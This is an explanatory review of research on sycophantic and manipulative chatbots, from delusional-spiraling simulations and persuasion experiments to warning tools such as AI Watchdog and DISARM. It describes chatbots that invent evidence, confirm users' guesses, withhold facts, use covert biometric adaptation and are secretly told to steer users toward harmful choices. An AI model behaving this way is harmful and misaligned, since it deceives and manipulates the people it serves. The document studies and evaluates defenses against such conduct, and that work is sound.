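A chatbot that was always sycophantic and could invent evidence misled half of the naive users. They became convinced of one view or the other depending on which they had happened to voice first. Even a sycophancy rate of 10 percent misled significantly more users than an impartial chatbot did. A chatbot that invented evidence at random misled fewer users than the sycophantic one at every rate, because its inventions did not build on what the user had just said.

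Restricting the chatbot to true statements helped naive users but did not fully protect them. By a rough calculation from the model's parameters, about 15 percent of them would eventually become 99 percent sure of the falsehood if the chatbot was always sycophantic. While a user is less than about 71 percent sure of the falsehood, they voice the true view often enough that the chatbot's selections push them toward the truth on average. Above that level, the selections push them toward the falsehood on average, and a few unlucky replies early on can be enough to take a user past it.

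Informed users did far better than naive users. PPC Land notes that the chart of their results goes up to only 1.5 percent, while the chart for naive users goes up to 60 percent. Informed users' rate was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot when the sycophancy rate was between 10 and 50 percent. It declined at sycophancy rates of 60 percent and above, because informed users quickly notice when a chatbot agrees nearly all the time and stop relying on it.

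A truthful sycophantic chatbot misled informed users slightly more often than one that could invent evidence. Chandra and colleagues suspect that its sycophancy is harder to detect, and the parameters support this explanation. When a user states the true view, an impartial chatbot agrees 60 percent of the time, a truthful sycophantic one agrees 84 percent of the time, and one that can invent evidence always agrees.

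Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, repeated the simulation with conversations of 50 rounds and a chatbot that could invent evidence.

| Sycophancy rate | Naive users misled | Informed users misled |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 44.5% | Below 0.2% |
| 100% | 50.6% | Below 0.2% |

At every other rate, too, fewer than 0.2 percent of informed users were 99 percent sure at the end of the conversation. Konigsberg counted only users who were that sure, and ran 800 to 1,500 conversations per rate for informed users, which is too few to detect the small increases that Chandra and colleagues found. The two sets of results therefore don't conflict.

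### Whether an ideal reasoner can be deluded

Chandra and colleagues state in their title that sycophantic chatbots cause delusional spiraling "even in ideal Bayesians", but a standard result in probability theory limits how far this can be true.

Imagine 200 conversations. In 100 of them vaccines really are dangerous, and in the other 100 they are safe, which matches the user's starting belief of 50 percent. If the user has a correct model of the chatbot, then being 99 percent sure means being wrong at most once for every 99 times that the user is right. The user can be right about danger in at most 100 conversations. Of the 100 conversations in which vaccines are safe, the user can therefore become 99 percent sure of danger in only about one. In general:

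chance of becoming 99% sure of a falsehood ≤ starting odds of the falsehood / 99

From even odds, the limit is 1/99, or about 1 percent. It follows because the odds, multiplied round by round, form a martingale when the falsehood is false. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present one, so it can rarely grow to 99 times its starting size. The limit applies to a conversation of any length and to any chatbot strategy, including lying, as long as the user correctly understands that strategy.

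The naive user in the simulation exceeds the limit fifty times over because they wrongly believe the chatbot's replies are impartial. Calling this user an ideal Bayesian is technically correct but misleading, since applying Bayes' rule perfectly doesn't help someone who is wrong about their source.

The informed user matches the title more closely, and the effect on this user is small. By a rough calculation, even a user who rightly trusts an impartial chatbot will become 99 percent sure of the falsehood about 0.8 percent of the time, because the evidence is sometimes misleading by chance. That is already close to the limit for a user with a correct model of the chatbot, so sycophancy can raise the rate only slightly. Each rate is based on 10,000 conversations, so differences of about a quarter of a percentage point are statistically significant.

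Chandra and colleagues reply that small risks matter at scale, and quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people." By the same arithmetic, a perfectly impartial chatbot would mislead nearly 8 million people out of a billion. Neither figure is a forecast, because the researchers chose the parameters without claiming that they match real conversations.

The limit is looser when the user doesn't know the sycophancy rate. The informed user starts out treating every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, so the 1 percent limit applies to the average across those rates. The user can exceed it at some rates if they stay below it at others. This fits the simulations, in which moderately sycophantic chatbots misled more informed users than extremely sycophantic ones did.

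The limit loosens more when the user considered the truth about the chatbot less likely beforehand. If the user thought there was a one in ten chance that the chatbot was of the kind it actually is, the limit for that kind is ten times higher, or about 10 percent. At a chance of one in fifty, the limit is about 50 percent and offers hardly any protection. On this account, a general warning can help a great deal by getting users to consider a possibility they had ignored, even if they remain unsure about it.

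The limit also depends on the user's starting belief. Someone who begins 80 percent sure of the falsehood has odds of four to one, so the limit is about 4 percent even if their model of the chatbot is correct. Users who bring their own theory to a chatbot are probably closer to this case than to having no opinion.

Chandra and colleagues argue that if an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, real people must be more so. But in their model only the naive user is clearly vulnerable. The informed user hardly is, so the case that informed people are at risk has to rest on evidence about real people, who can't do the model's calculations in their heads and may not want to. PPC Land reports that Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, two users whose cases the researchers cite, came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic but kept spiraling. The model's informed user would have backed away, but the model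 leaves out attachment to a belief and the difficulty of giving one up after weeks of conversation.

### Influence on the next person

Konigsberg adds a step to the model in which the user talks for ten rounds to a friend who has never used the chatbot. The user speaks honestly, and the friend takes what the user says at face value. Konigsberg then compares the friend's final belief in the truth with what it would have been if the user's chatbot had been impartial, and calls the difference contagion.

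At a sycophancy rate of 80 percent, the difference is 9.8 percentage points when the user is naive and 9.4 when the user is informed. Konigsberg concludes that informed users protect themselves almost completely but barely protect other people, because the informed users' moderate-sounding views still contain a hidden bias.

Most of the 9-point difference has a simpler explanation, which is that the friend learns less. An informed user who has talked to a highly sycophantic chatbot has learned almost nothing about vaccines and is still close to 50 percent. What they tell a friend is therefore close to random, and the friend learns almost nothing either. If the user had talked to an impartial chatbot, the friend would have learned something true. That loss is real, but "contagion" is a poor name for it because it is different from passing on a falsehood.

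The results for a truthful chatbot support this reading. When informed users talked to one, contagion was indistinguishable from zero, and at several sycophancy rates the friend ended up slightly closer to the truth than with an impartial chatbot. Konigsberg treats this difference as noise, and it may be. But knowing a chatbot's slant is most valuable when the chatbot still has to tell the truth. A user who knows that a truthful chatbot always looks for support should learn roughly 20 to 45 percent more from each reply, measured in log odds, than from an impartial chatbot's reply, because the reply depends on both pieces of evidence instead of one.

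### An experiment with five kinds of feedback

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reach a related result with a different model and then test it on people. In their model, the user suggests a hypothesis and the AI supplies examples that would be typical if the hypothesis were true. The user takes these examples for independent evidence.

Suppose 100 users all think one explanation is 70 percent likely and another 30 percent. On average, 70 of them will suggest the first and 30 the second. Each user then sees more and more examples that fit their suggestion and grows surer of it. In the end, about 70 are convinced of the first explanation and 30 of the second, whichever is true. Nearly all of them are more confident, but as a group they have learned nothing, because the split is the same as at the start.

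Batista and Griffiths adapted a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason for their experiment. The 557 participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people think of a narrower one, such as "each number increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants stated a hypothesis and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence. Each participant got one of five kinds of feedback.

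| Feedback from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences that break the participant's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Enthusiastic praise, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% | Not stated |
| Sequences that fit the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

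Every sequence the chatbot was instructed to choose obeyed the true rule, so it could mislead people without telling them anything false. Someone who had guessed "increases by 2" might see 8, 10, 12, which is a correct example but doesn't help them find the rule. Among participants who never found the rule, those who saw sequences that fitted their guess became 10.5 points more confident on average, while those who saw sequences that didn't fit became 15.8 points less confident.

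Participants found the rule about as rarely with the ordinary chatbot as with the one instructed to confirm their guesses. Batista and Griffiths report that the two chatbots were statistically equivalent, but for finding the rule they counted any difference of less than 11.9 percentage points as negligible, which is a very generous limit when the success rates were 6 and 8 percent. The difference between the ordinary chatbot and random sequences is much better supported (23.6 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13.2 to 34.0). Some of that difference could be due to uneven dropout, since 16 percent of participants who saw random sequences gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2 percent of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

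Surprisingly, random sequences worked better than ones chosen to prove people wrong. A sequence such as 2, 8, 14 rules out the guess "increases by 2" but still fits "even numbers in increasing order", which is also too narrow. Random even numbers may have ruled out several wrong guesses at once. If so, telling an assistant to disagree helps less than getting examples unrelated to one's own opinion.

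The experiment did not include a warning, so it shows how selected examples affect people who have no reason to suspect the selection, but not whether knowing about it would have helped. Knowing may not have helped, because people tend not to notice one-sided evidence even when they have caused it themselves. Batista and Griffiths cite research in which people searched online for phrases such as "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health effects" and did not recognize that their search was slanted or correct for it.

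Knowledge might still help in a way that none of these models includes, because a person talking to a real assistant can ask for different information. The judge can only interpret what the prosecutor reports, and Chandra and colleagues' informed user can only discount the replies. A participant who knew that the chatbot was choosing sequences to suit their guess could have asked whether 3, 5, 7 fits the rule, without having to work out how much to discount 8, 10, 12.

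## When the system understands the user better than the user understands it

In the models of sycophancy, an informed user knows how the chatbot behaves, while the chatbot uses only the opinion the user has just stated. With a real assistant, the positions may be reversed. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations can draw on a detailed record of what a user believes, worries about and finds convincing. The user often has only a rough idea of what the company behind the assistant wants and how the assistant arrives at its answers.

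Friestad and Wright's model covers both what the target knows about the agent and what the agent knows about the target. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* adapts the second kind of knowledge to AI as "user-knowledge". This includes information the system has before a conversation, such as a stored profile, and information it gains during the conversation. User-knowledge matters as long as it changes what the system writes, whether or not the system is aware of anything.

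### Subtracting an average

An invented example shows how this asymmetry can make discounting fail. Ana talks to a chatbot that supports a new tram line. Arguments about cost raise her support by 2 points out of 100, and arguments about fairness raise it by 12. A chatbot that knows nothing about her uses each kind half the time, so it moves her by 7 points on average. Ana wants to remove all of this influence and has read that the chatbot moves people by 7 points, so she subtracts 7 points from her support afterward.

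| | Moves Ana by | Left after she subtracts 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost argument | 2 | −5 |
| Fairness argument | 12 | +5 |
| Untargeted chatbot, on average | 7 | 0 |
| Targeted chatbot | 12 | +5 |

With the untargeted chatbot, Ana corrects too much half the time and too little the other half, so over many topics her errors cancel out. A chatbot that knows what moves her always uses the fairness argument, so she always corrects too little. Discounting by a proportion has a similar problem. If she halves the chatbot's effect, as people roughly did when they learned a chatbot's purpose, the untargeted chatbot still moves her 3.5 points and the targeted one 6.

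Ana could subtract 12 instead, but only if she knew that fairness arguments were her weak point and that the chatbot was exploiting it. If she were wrong about the targeting, she would overcorrect by 5 points on average.

The asymmetry matters more when the system is better at guessing what moves a user. If the chatbot picks Ana's weak point 60 percent of the time, it moves her by 8 points on average, and only 1 point remains after she corrects for its influence. At 90 percent, 4 points remain. The asymmetry also matters only if people differ in what moves them. If fairness arguments worked best on everyone, a chatbot could use them without knowing anything about Ana, and the published average would already be 12.

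### When the persuader knows how much a user discounts

A persuader can also take a user's discounting into account. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, model a person who moves only part of the way from an old belief to the one that the evidence justifies:

new belief = old belief + a × (justified belief − old belief)

If a is 1, the person reasons perfectly, and if a is 0, they ignore the message. As in the prosecutor example, the persuader decides how reliable its messages will be, and the person knows that reliability.

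One of their numerical examples can be put in terms of investing. An investor thinks a company has a 10 percent chance of success. She can stay out, make a small investment that gains 4 or loses 1, or make a large one that gains 54 or loses 51. The small investment is worthwhile if success is at least 20 percent likely, and the large one becomes the better choice at 50 percent. Her adviser earns most if she makes the large investment and nothing if she stays out. The adviser sends a "buy" tip for every company that will succeed and for some that will fail.

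| How far she moves toward the evidence | What the adviser assumes | Tips that prove right | Her belief after a tip | Her choice | Her average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the way | She moves all the way | 50% | 18% | Stays out | 0 |
| A fifth of the way | The truth | 60% | 20% | Small investment | 0.33 |
| A third of the way | She moves all the way | 50% | 23% | Small investment | 0.30 |
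| A third of the way | The truth | 40% | 20% | Small investment | 0.25 |

An adviser who knows how much an investor discounts advice gives her just enough evidence to make her act. This helps a very skeptical investor, who would otherwise have been given too little evidence to act on, but it hurts a less skeptical one, because the adviser can mix in more bad tips and she will still follow the advice.

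Pan and colleagues also prove that persuasion never leaves such a person worse off on average than receiving no messages. If she invests after shifting her belief only part of the way, the full evidence would favor investing even more strongly. But this guarantee covers only people who underreact to evidence they understand. Suppose 15 percent of tips prove right and the investor shifts her belief three times as far as she should. She will then think success is 25 percent likely, make the small investment and lose an average of 0.25 each time. Users of a commercial chatbot may be in this position, since they don't know how reliable its advice is.

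The persuader can start without knowing the investor's discount and learn it from her choices. Pan and colleagues show that the persuader's total loss from having to learn it grows in proportion to log log T, where T is the number of interactions. This grows very slowly: with base-2 logarithms, log log T rises only from 3.3 to 4.9 as T goes from a thousand to a billion. The result assumes that the investor always discounts by the same fraction, so a user whose trust varies should be harder to exploit.

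### Simulated parties that model each other

People can also ask themselves why a persuader expects a particular message to work on them. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a small pilot test of this in which AI models played both the persuader and the receiver. The persuader initially succeeded in 29 of 30 scenarios. It succeeded in only 10 when the receiver reasoned skeptically about what the persuader was thinking, and in 17 when the persuader anticipated that skepticism and addressed it.

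The drop from 29 to 10 is far too large to be chance. The recovery is less certain, since a rough calculation puts it anywhere from zero to nearly 50 percentage points. If the recovery is real, skepticism protects a receiver less once the persuader expects it.

He and colleagues also ran 9,720 simulated dialogues in which the persuader admitted that it might recommend a bad option. They then asked the receiver how likely the persuader was to recommend a bad option relative to a good one. This ratio is 0 for a persuader that recommends only good options and 1 for one that recommends everything. The receivers' answers were accurate on average when the admission came with explicit calculations, but about 0.09 too low when it was in everyday language. A notice that an assistant "may sometimes" favor its sponsors could therefore lead users to underestimate the bias, if people respond as these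 models did.

Simulations can show what happens when a receiver reasons in a certain way, and researchers can easily compare many combinations. But simulations can't show how many people reason that way, or whether anyone would keep doing so while trying to get something done. The results also depend heavily on which model plays the receiver. In another test by He and colleagues, one persuader using simple appeals succeeded with a small Gemma model 99 percent of the time and with a large DeepSeek model 12 percent of the time. The only human participants were 25 AI researchers who compared the messages, and the study didn't measure whether the messages changed their minds.

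### How much tailoring helps in practice

In experiments with people, tailoring has mostly helped less than the example of Ana suggests. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had GPT-4 argue against 3,681 Americans' opinions on immigration or on teachers' political views in the classroom. One group read a generic message, and another read a message based on their own characteristics and beliefs. A third group debated the model for six turns, and a fourth had a conversation in which it encouraged them to find their own reasons to change their minds.

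Most versions moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored message was not clearly more persuasive than the generic one. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could have detected differences larger than about 1.5 points. That rules out a large benefit, but tailoring could still have added about 1.5 points, which would be more than a third of the message's total effect.

Argyle and colleagues also had an AI model summarize each message's main argument in a sentence. The summaries were much the same whether or not the message was tailored, so GPT-4 seems to have changed the presentation more than the argument. The study is therefore a weak test of the danger in Ana's case, where the chatbot's advantage comes from choosing a different argument for each person. They note that they tested only one set of demographic and political characteristics, and that harder-to-obtain information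 might matter more.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, a large experiment that Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025, found that simply providing information was the most effective strategy and that conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites it as one of the large studies that found little benefit from tailoring over a strong generic prompt.

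Other studies have found larger benefits. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions* cites research in which messages adapted to people's personality, ideology or moral values had more influence than generic ones. It also describes an experiment in which chatbots were better at changing users' views of genetically modified food when given the users' demographics and perceptions of risk. However, Salvi and colleagues withdrew their frequently cited claim that personal information made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive in debates.

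The conflict may arise because some information about a person is much more useful than the rest. Knowing a person's age and party may do little to help predict which argument for a tram line would convince them, whereas knowing that they worry about fares helps a good deal. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, gave a persuader this more useful kind of information. The persuader had to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The target lacked four of nine facts about the proposals' effects. Learning two particular facts would lead it to choose the persuader's proposal, but learning all four would lead it to choose a different one, so the persuader had to reveal some true facts and withhold others. In half the games, the persuader could see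 what the target knew and valued. In the rest, it had to ask or guess.

In the first experiment, the target was a simple program that chose whatever best suited its values given the facts it had. OpenAI's o3 did very well when it could see the program's knowledge and values, but no better than chance when it had to find them out. Human persuaders did moderately well in both cases. When the targets were people, o3 did better than human persuaders, and the difference was significant when it could see what the target knew or thought. The last experiment used people's real opinions, and the persuader saw only their answers to a few survey questions.

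The model was therefore bad at working out what the target wanted but good at using that information once it was provided. That is a concern for assistants with a stored profile, which already have the information. o3 dates from 2025, and newer models may be better at asking. The human experiments also show that a model can persuade people without detailed information about them, which makes it harder to tell how much the extra information contributes.

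### AI against expert persuaders

Skilled people should be hard to beat if persuasion depended mainly on understanding the individual. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with several groups of human persuaders in written conversations about British policies. The participants they tried to persuade didn't learn whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

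| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved attitudes | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the topics and prepared in advance. Their coaching consisted of eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, but it did not significantly improve their results. In a separate experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to professional fundraisers.

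The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provided. It wrote almost 300 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, 95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. But the limit changed length, speed and content at once, so the result can't show that the claims themselves made the difference.

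Human persuaders said that in 71 percent of their conversations they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others. This is modest evidence that paying attention to the individual added little, although it relies on the persuaders' own descriptions. The AI may also have chosen its facts in response to what people wrote, which would be a form of tailoring.

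A chatbot that persuades by sheer volume doesn't have to find Ana's weak point. Her 7-point discount might still be wrong for her, but the chatbot wouldn't be choosing its arguments to exploit that error.

### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

Wei and colleagues gave a chatbot information that users can't easily notice themselves revealing. In their experiment, 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset with built-in sensors and each held four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had chosen. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received readings of the participant's heart rate and pupil size, along with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. In the other two, it received neither.

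Participants didn't know about the sensing during the first two conversations. They rated the adapting chatbot as more persuasive, by 1.42 points on a seven-point scale (0.66 to 2.17). Across all four conversations, participants shifted 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's position in conversations with sensing than in those without it (0.06 to 1.07). They moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without it.

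As Wei and colleagues acknowledge, these results don't show that the chatbot understood anyone's feelings. In a preliminary test, judges rarely noticed emotional adaptation unless the model had both the readings and the instructions, so the readings did affect its replies. But the experiment had no comparison with made-up readings, which might have worked just as well. The adapting chatbot also asked fewer questions and made more plain statements, which alone could have made it seem more persuasive.

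Before the third conversation, the experimenter told everyone that the chatbot would now read their heart rate and pupil size. The ratings then fell, and the advantage of sensing shrank from 1.42 points to a non-significant 0.33. The experiment can't establish that disclosure protected people, because the disclosed conversations always came last. By then, participants had already debated the chatbot twice and moved on to different topics. The ratings dropped suddenly at the midpoint, which makes gradual fatigue an unlikely explanation, but other differences between the two halves could have contributed. To isolate the effect of disclosure, researchers would have to tell a randomly chosen half of the participants about the sensing from the start.

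Attitudes moved about as much after the disclosure as before it, though the study was too small to rule out a difference. One participant, who knew about the sensing by then, said of the chatbot, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". A user can know that a system adapts to their pulse and still not know how a particular sentence would have read without that adaptation.

### Defenses that don't require understanding the system

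Users may be able to cope without matching the system's knowledge. If AI persuades mainly by supplying facts, a user can check them in the same way whether or not the system chose them for that user. But checking is difficult during the conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the AI made about 37 checkable claims. How strongly people felt that the AI had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

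Checking a system's claims also doesn't reveal what it left out. In Moore and colleagues' game, every fact could be true and the target would still end up with the wrong proposal. The target could have defeated this strategy by asking for all nine facts, even without knowing the persuader's aims. Asking a shopping assistant for a table probably helps for a similar reason. Real questions seldom have a fixed list of relevant facts, so users may need another source to find out what is missing.

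Outside sources may also weaken an AI's influence over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). They don't know why, but people may have heard other arguments or forgotten the conversation. When someone consults the same assistant every day, its influence has less time to fade.

General experience can help too, at least for AI models. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had language models judge job applications, insurance claims and used-car advertisements written by other models. The judging models could check only a limited number of claims and had no access to the writers' strategies. They made better decisions after receiving a summary of what had worked in earlier games. People might likewise learn which kinds of claims to check, though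 the study didn't test this.

The simplest defense is wholesale distrust. Ana could decide in advance that no chatbot will change her mind about the tram line. If she sticks to this, the chatbot has no influence on her, whether it would otherwise have moved her by 2 points or 12, and she doesn't need to know how it works.

The drawback is that she also rejects whatever is true and useful. Mahmud and colleagues measure this separately in their games. They count every claim the judging model rejects as "skepticism", and every true claim it rejects as "paranoia". A judge that rejects everything never accepts a false claim, but it gets the highest possible paranoia score.

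Pan and colleagues' example illustrates how much an investor can forgo by discounting advice. An investor who ignores every tip gains nothing, even if the adviser is honest. One who moves her belief a third of the way toward the evidence gains 0.25 on average, even from an adviser who exploits her discounting. By a simple calculation, an investor who moves less than a ninth of the way would not invest even if the adviser had proof that the company would succeed. If an honest adviser tipped only successful companies, an investor who fully trusted the tips would gain 5.4 on average.

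Ana would lose less if she distrusted the assistant only on subjects where its operator has something to gain, but to do that she would have to know what the operator wants.

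## Tools that flag manipulation during a conversation

If users seldom notice an assistant's influence on their own, a second system could read along and point it out. Two experiments from 2026 tested such tools. In both, people who had the tool were less influenced by the chatbot. However, the first tool did not detectably improve their ability to spot manipulation, and the second relied on information that an outside tool would not have.

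### From detection to decision

Suppose a travel assistant describes one hotel in three warm sentences and another in a single flat one. A monitoring tool first has to detect the imbalance, and it may miss it or raise a false alarm when the first hotel simply has more to describe. If the tool reads only the conversation, it also can't detect that the assistant left out a third hotel.

The tool's designers then have to decide when it should interrupt. A warning after the booking comes too late, but people may ignore one that appears while they are busy reading. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2026) cites brain-imaging research in which people disregarded warnings much more often when these interrupted a task than when they came at a quieter moment.

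Next, the tool has to explain the problem without demanding too much attention. Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version of their tool. The participants rarely used a side panel that listed every tactic found so far, and described it as overwhelming. They preferred a short label under the message, with optional details.

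Most tools that flag manipulation leave the decision to the user. *VIGIL* (Kang, 2026) describes a tool that marks web page passages that may trigger cognitive biases, but never blocks or removes anything by itself. Users can ignore a good warning or obey a bad one. Smith and colleagues also worry that a warning tool could make people feel safe continuing to talk to a manipulative chatbot.

### The AI Watchdog experiment

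AI Watchdog, from August 2026, is an animated dog beside the chat window. It sits while an AI classifier checks each reply, and barks when the classifier detects one of five tactics: flattery, favoring a brand, claiming human experiences, slipping in topics the user never raised, and encouraging something harmful.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 Americans, in five groups of 30, plan a week in Paris and then research the pros and cons of social media for a work presentation. The chatbot, based on GPT-4o, had instructions to use one of the tactics in 10 of its 28 replies, and participants made a choice after each of those 10 replies. For example, the chatbot favored a hotel that cost more and had lower Google ratings than the alternative, which participants could check. They could also click a flag on any message they thought was manipulative.

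| Group | What participants did | Manipulative replies they flagged | Choices that followed the chatbot's steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | Only the two tasks | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | Read about the five tactics beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing with exercise | Also wrote a manipulative message themselves | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warning | Saw a warning they could dismiss whenever the dog barked | 4.3% | 53.7% |
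| Warning with forced reflection | Had to type a response to each warning before continuing | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss made a significant difference to their choices. It reduced compliance by 18 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 8 to 28. Half of the people without a tool chose the worse hotel, compared with 13 percent of those who saw this warning.

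The experiment doesn't show that such warnings work better than a briefing. The warning did about 6 points better, but by a rough calculation the true difference could be anywhere from 17 points in the warning's favor to 4 points in the briefing's. All four groups that got some form of help followed the chatbot less often than the group that got none, so smaller benefits may have gone undetected.

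Poonsiriwong and colleagues predicted that forced reflection would work best, because it has reduced overreliance on AI in some one-off decisions. Forced reflection was not significantly better than the simple warning, and may have been worse. The dog barked at about 13 of the 28 replies, and participants could type anything to dismiss the warning, so many may have stopped reflecting well before the end.

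Following the chatbot was also not always a mistake. After most tactics, participants accepted or declined a suggestion, and a suggestion can be good even if a compliment comes with it. The researchers counted unanswered choices as resistance, and 18 percent of answers were missing at the last choice in each task. If people who saw warnings skipped more choices, part of the drop in compliance came from skipped choices rather than resistance.

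### Different choices without more recognition

Four in five participants flagged nothing, and no version of the tool significantly increased flagging. Afterward, participants rated how present manipulative tactics had been. The choices of the group with the dismissible warning had changed the most, but its average rating was 3.1 out of 7, no higher than the 3.5 from the group without a tool.

The way recognition was measured may explain part of this, since someone who has just seen the dog bark at a message has little reason to flag it again. That doesn't explain the ratings at the end, but with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a modest rise in awareness.

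It is also possible that people really did resist without recognizing much manipulation. A warning just before a choice could make them hesitate even if they don't know what is wrong with the chatbot's suggestion. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suspect that the simple warning works through quick, automatic judgment and that typing a response uses up the attention people need to examine the message. They didn't measure attention, so this is a guess.

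In Friestad and Wright's example, the student recognizes the sales tactic and then decides how to respond. Here, the response seems to have changed without that recognition. The book experiment showed nearly the opposite, since labels made many more people notice the promotion but had little effect on what they chose. Researchers therefore can't use either recognition or resistance as a measure of the other.

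The distinction also matters to users, since someone who hesitates only because a dog barked may turn down good suggestions along with bad ones. The compliance figures can't rule this out because they cover only choices that the chatbot was trying to steer. Such a user may also be no better prepared for a conversation without the dog. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) similarly reports that conversations with AI reduced people's belief in misinformation but did not give them lasting skill at judging it.

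### DISARM

DISARM, a tool by Smith and colleagues from October 2026, gives users more information. After the chatbot's third reply, it shows a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative and names the kind of pressure in the latest message (emotional, cognitive or social). From then on, a small label appears under every manipulative reply. Users who click on the reply see the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, how it may be affecting them, and the hidden aim it may serve. A summary modeled on a nutrition label shows what share of the replies used a tactic and what a better assistant would have done.

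The researchers tested it with 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had instructions to secretly steer them toward something harmful. When people asked about managing money, for instance, it nudged them toward high-risk decisions. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

People without DISARM moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's position, and people with it moved 3.3. After adjustment for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (7.9 to 16.3). Smith and colleagues describe this as a 78 percent reduction in the chatbot's influence, but a rough calculation suggests the reduction could be anywhere from about half to 100 percent.

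The true share could be near the top of that range. The researchers offered participants topics on which they had given low ratings, so some of the movement in both groups would probably have happened without persuasion, as in Orchinik and Rand's experiments. But participants with DISARM may have been reluctant to admit that the chatbot had influenced them.

People with DISARM also trusted the chatbot's intentions much less (3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0), but few confronted it. They questioned its motives in only 4.6 percent of their messages and disputed its claims or reasoning in 28.4 percent. About 40 percent of their messages contained no resistance. People who wrote more messages without resistance moved further toward the chatbot's position (a correlation of 0.28), though they may simply have been easier to persuade.

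The researchers tested DISARM's opening notice, labels, explanations and summary together, so it is unclear which of them helped. Orchinik and Rand found that a general warning of a few sentences removed up to half of a chatbot's influence, so the notice might account for much of DISARM's effect. A comparison group that saw only the notice would show what the other parts add.

A more basic limitation is that DISARM displayed the tactic and aim the chatbot had planned before each reply, rather than detecting them itself. It was therefore closer to an intent disclosure that updates with every message than to an outside observer.

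Smith and colleagues tried to detect the tactics from the text alone. Two of them labeled 100 replies independently, and their agreement was only 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AI classifier's agreement with them was close to chance (0.01 to 0.11). The two people who checked AI Watchdog's conversations agreed much more (0.78), probably because the chatbot in them had instructions to use a few rather obvious tactics. DISARM's chatbot could use 17 tactics, and the researchers had made it subtler after interviewees saw through the first version without help.

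### Teaching people beforehand

An alternative to these tools is to teach people about manipulation before they encounter it. In one form of this teaching, which psychologists call inoculation by analogy with vaccines, people see a weakened example of a manipulative tactic so that they can resist the real thing later. In the game *Bad News*, for example, players take the role of someone who produces misinformation. Afterward, they judge tweets that use common misinformation techniques to be less reliable.

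Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with about 37,000 people in which inoculation made people better at telling misinformation from reliable content, without making them distrustful in general. They also cite five studies with about 7,300 people in which inoculation helped people identify emotional manipulation, but helped them judge what was true only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy. True statements can be emotional too, so recognizing a technique isn't enough to judge whether a claim is correct.

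Inoculation also did poorly in a direct comparison. In *From TikTok to Telegram*, Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues (2026) tested five measures against social media misinformation with 1,004 people. Fact-checks and indicators of suspicious content improved judgments of accuracy, and community notes helped somewhat, but the researchers report no such improvement from inoculation.

Lessons about AI have had mixed results. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian high school students to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also covered how it works, its typical errors and how to use it wisely. The longer text took about four minutes to read. The students then solved eight math puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong for half of the puzzles.

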